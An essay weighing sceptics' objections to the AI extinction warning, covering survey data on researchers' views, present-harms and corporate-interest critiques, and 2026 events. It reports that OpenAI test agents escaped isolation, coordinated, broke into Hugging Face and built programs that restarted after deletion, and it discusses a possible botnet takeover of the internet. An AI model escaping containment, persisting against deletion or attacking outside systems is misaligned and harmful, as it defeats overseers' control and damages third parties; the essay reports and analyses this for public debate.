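Many sceptics pointed to driverless cars, which had repeatedly missed the dates their makers promised. If AI still couldn't drive reliably, it seemed an unlikely threat to the species. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a more technical argument. Wong (2023), in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, quoted her as saying that the newest models were "just more data and parameters", with no fundamental change in how they worked. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training.)

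Driverless cars are now a poor example, since Waymo sells rides without a human driver in several American cities. Driving was also never a good measure of the danger, because a system that can't handle roadworks may still be very good at breaking into computers.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) adds that the agents assigned work to one another and built programs that restarted themselves after being deleted. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

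Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave her personal view that the incident was "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

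The incident shows that agents can pursue a goal nobody gave them, work together on it and attack outsiders along the way, but not that they could kill anyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. It should be clear by September 2027 whether he was right about the timing.

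In the same essay, Amodei agrees with the sceptics about the models of 2023, writing that those models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Whittaker's description of GPT-4 was therefore fair, but the Statement makes no claim about GPT-4. The disagreement was about how quickly later systems would improve, and the sceptics have been largely wrong about that.

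Wong has shifted a little. In 2023 he called the AI apocalypse science fiction, but in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) he described the industry's apocalyptic voices as more panicked and "harder to dismiss".

### Nobody had described a route to extinction

Andrew Ng, Abbeel's doctoral adviser, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He also relayed an argument from the investor Marc Andreessen that new technologies regularly cause moral panics. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. Such false alarms are a good reason to start with a low estimate of the risk, but they can't rule out a real danger, as nuclear weapons show.

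Ng promised to keep an open mind and to consult people who might see how AI could cause extinction. His conclusion doesn't seem to have changed. In October 2023 he called the threat vastly exaggerated (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023). In September 2026 he still called extinction warnings science fiction and a wave of publicity meant to shape regulation (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026). A month later he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that the AI community has "real problems to solve" but that fear-mongering has long been used to win publicity and influence politicians. The same issue described the Hugging Face break-in in detail.

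He was right that the Statement doesn't describe how AI could cause extinction, but longer texts do, including the Science paper. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the usual candidates, such as loss of control and biological weapons made with the help of AI. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (January 2026) distinguishes a fast "rogue AI" event from gradual disempowerment, in which companies and governments might replace workers, officials and soldiers with AI until they no longer needed people for anything. People would then have little power to ensure that the economy kept feeding them.

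Most of these stories explain a catastrophe better than they explain extinction. A pandemic that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave 8 million survivors, some of them on remote islands. To kill everyone, something would then have to hunt down the survivors or make the planet uninhabitable. Loss of control matters so much to the argument because an AI system beyond human control, unlike a virus, might aim to do that.

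Even some of the most worried researchers describe the risk carefully. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment. In that case, he wrote, "most people could die". On the sceptical side, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts that misuse of AI could cause massive death. It considers extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely but "not an impossibility".

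Defenders of the Statement can reply that Ng is asking for too much detail. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. But this reply assumes that AI will outmatch humanity as a grandmaster outmatches a beginner, which sceptics doubt. It also makes the claim hard to disprove, because sceptics could never rule out every way AI might cause human extinction.

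### Tool or agent?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, rejected the idea of a rogue AI. "Ascribing agency to a tool is a mistake," she told a digital rights conference in June 2023 (Ryan-Mosley, 2023, *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*). On this view, a tool has no desires of its own, so the danger always comes from the people who use it.

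Many AI researchers also think of AI as a tool. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a publication, graduate training or work experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. They rated nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

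The table gives their answers before the reading. The group averages run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
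| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think the risks were overstated and an off switch would always work. For the opposing view of off switches, Field cites the paper that Abbeel co-wrote.

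The two camps overlap. In the first and third rows, 77% agreed with one statement and 43% with the other, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can think others exaggerate the danger and still want researchers to worry about it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. 63% of respondents had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It could also be that people who already worry about AI read more about it. The short texts barely changed respondents' views, though a five-minute passage is a weak test.

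The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded, so the 77% represents about 85 people. Those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The sample included about ten safety researchers at most, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The survey is good evidence that experts were divided, but it can't show what most of the field believed.

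It also predates the Hugging Face break-in, which makes the simple version of the tool view harder to defend. Gebru could rightly answer that people were still responsible, because OpenAI built the agents, told them to hack software and failed to isolate them. But that doesn't make the agents easier to control, and whether they "really" wanted anything matters little to a company whose servers they are attacking.

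### Present harms

Gebru also complained that talk of extinction is a diversion. Frederike Kaltheuner, then director of technology and human rights at Human Rights Watch, asked "Whose extinction?" and called the talk "a bit cynical", because AI was already hurting marginalised people. Ryan-Mosley cites algorithms that discriminate when they score people's risk of committing welfare fraud. Gebru has kept up this objection, including in *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, a later episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. An article in Scientific American likewise accused AI companies of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

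Dan Hendrycks of CAIS replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and he counted bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent ones.

This answer is good for a society but weaker for a parliamentary committee with time for only two bills a year. Ng made that point in his 2023 letter, arguing that regulators who spend their time stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons aren't spending it on data privacy. How much the two agendas compete depends on the policy. An outside auditor with access to a model can test it for both racial bias and help with biological weapons in the same visit, whereas a research grant can go to only one of two projects.

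Lazar and colleagues made the sharper argument that the signatories faced a dilemma. If they thought existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. If the signatories thought the danger was a long way off, harms already happening should come first. Lazar and colleagues believed most signatories held the second view.

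This argument had a gap even in 2023, because a distant danger can be urgent if the defences take a long time to build. If humanity has twenty years to learn to control very capable AI and needs fifteen, it can't wait ten years before starting.

The second half of the dilemma applies to fewer signatories in late 2026. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The first half is therefore more pressing, as is the question of why the data centres are still running.

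Critics have made the same objection to the Science paper Abbeel co-wrote. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* includes it in an account of how debate moved from real-world harm to existential risk. The objection is only partly fair, since the paper calls for funding for ethical use as well as safety.

The public still debates AI's present harms. Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. These harms might have received even more attention without the Statement. How much attention they deserve depends on priorities, and someone could accept every fact about the Hugging Face incident and still think that welfare claimants should come first.

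### The companies' interests

Wong argued in a 2023 article that the warning served the companies that signed it. He said that calling a product a possible threat to humanity is good advertising because it makes the product sound powerful, and that asking for regulation protects a company from blame when something goes wrong. Whittaker called the industry's proposals "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", because the companies would help to design any new agency and could weaken it from within. Wong also pointed out that days after Sam Altman asked the Senate for regulation, Altman said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if the EU's rules were too strict. Altman then said the company had no plans to leave.

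This explains the executives' signatures better than the professors'. More than a hundred AI professors had signed at launch, and Hinton had given up a job at Google to speak freely. Most of the professors had little to gain from making OpenAI's products sound powerful, though academics can own shares and start-ups too. Wong himself accepted that Bengio and some others were sincere, and noted that Altman had written about the danger before OpenAI existed.

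Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked, "If you think this is so dangerous, why are you still building it?" Stuart Russell gave one answer in The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026). He believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but that investors would fire any who did so alone. If one of four equal competitors stops, the other three carry on, and dangerous AI arrives only slightly later. But all four can make this argument, so it would excuse any amount of building.

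Amodei answers that stopping is "infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and the world would lose its benefits. But he now wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff have moved from developing more capable models to alignment and related projects.

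Signing the Statement required almost no sacrifice from an executive, but Anthropic's six-week training delay does require some. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The delay also suggests that Russell overstated his case, since a company can evidently slow down a little on its own.

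Still, Anthropic's existing models stay on sale during the delay. Amodei also writes that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond the same way. If caution attracts staff and customers, a cautious act can't show whether the motive is safety or profit. The same problem arises with Hubinger's warning, which some readers took for "fear marketing" before the share sale. But he also said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which a company would be unlikely to advertise.

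The charge about regulation is easier to examine because proposals are public. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, along with limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones. But he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and a company seeking weak rules would be more likely to ask Congress to override state laws.

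Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes an objection that applies even if everyone involved is sincere. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The leader benefits if everyone slows down equally. Karpf therefore asks whether the industry should set its own pace at all. A law written by people outside the industry would meet his objection in a way that a voluntary delay, however sincere, does not.

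### An ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the fear of extinction to a set of beliefs they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for seven movements, including transhumanism, which aims to enhance people through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who might live in the far future. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, these ideologies present AGI as either the start of an age of abundance or a dire threat to humanity. Gebru and Torres suggest that these beliefs, rather than evidence, may have motivated the Statement.

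The worry about longtermism has some merit. If the future could hold a trillion people, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on average, and almost any present sacrifice starts to look justified. Bruce Schneier, who signed the Statement and regretted it, warned on his blog, Schneier on Security, in October 2023 that a dogmatic longtermist would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people today to prevent a prophesied extinction.

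In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticises his own side too. He complains of "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk and says that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024.

People can sign the Statement without accepting longtermism, because the expected loss is already large if it counts only people alive today. The claim that longtermism motivated the signatories is also hard to reconcile with the charge of cynical marketing, since an executive who truly believes in a coming apocalypse isn't inventing it to sell software, though different signatories may have had different reasons.

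Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who signed the Statement, gave more ordinary reasons in an interview with Royle (2026), *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. She mentioned the pandemic and the years when investors in the internet and social media didn't talk enough about what could go wrong. Asked how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, she said, "It's not zero," and that anything more precise would be a guess.
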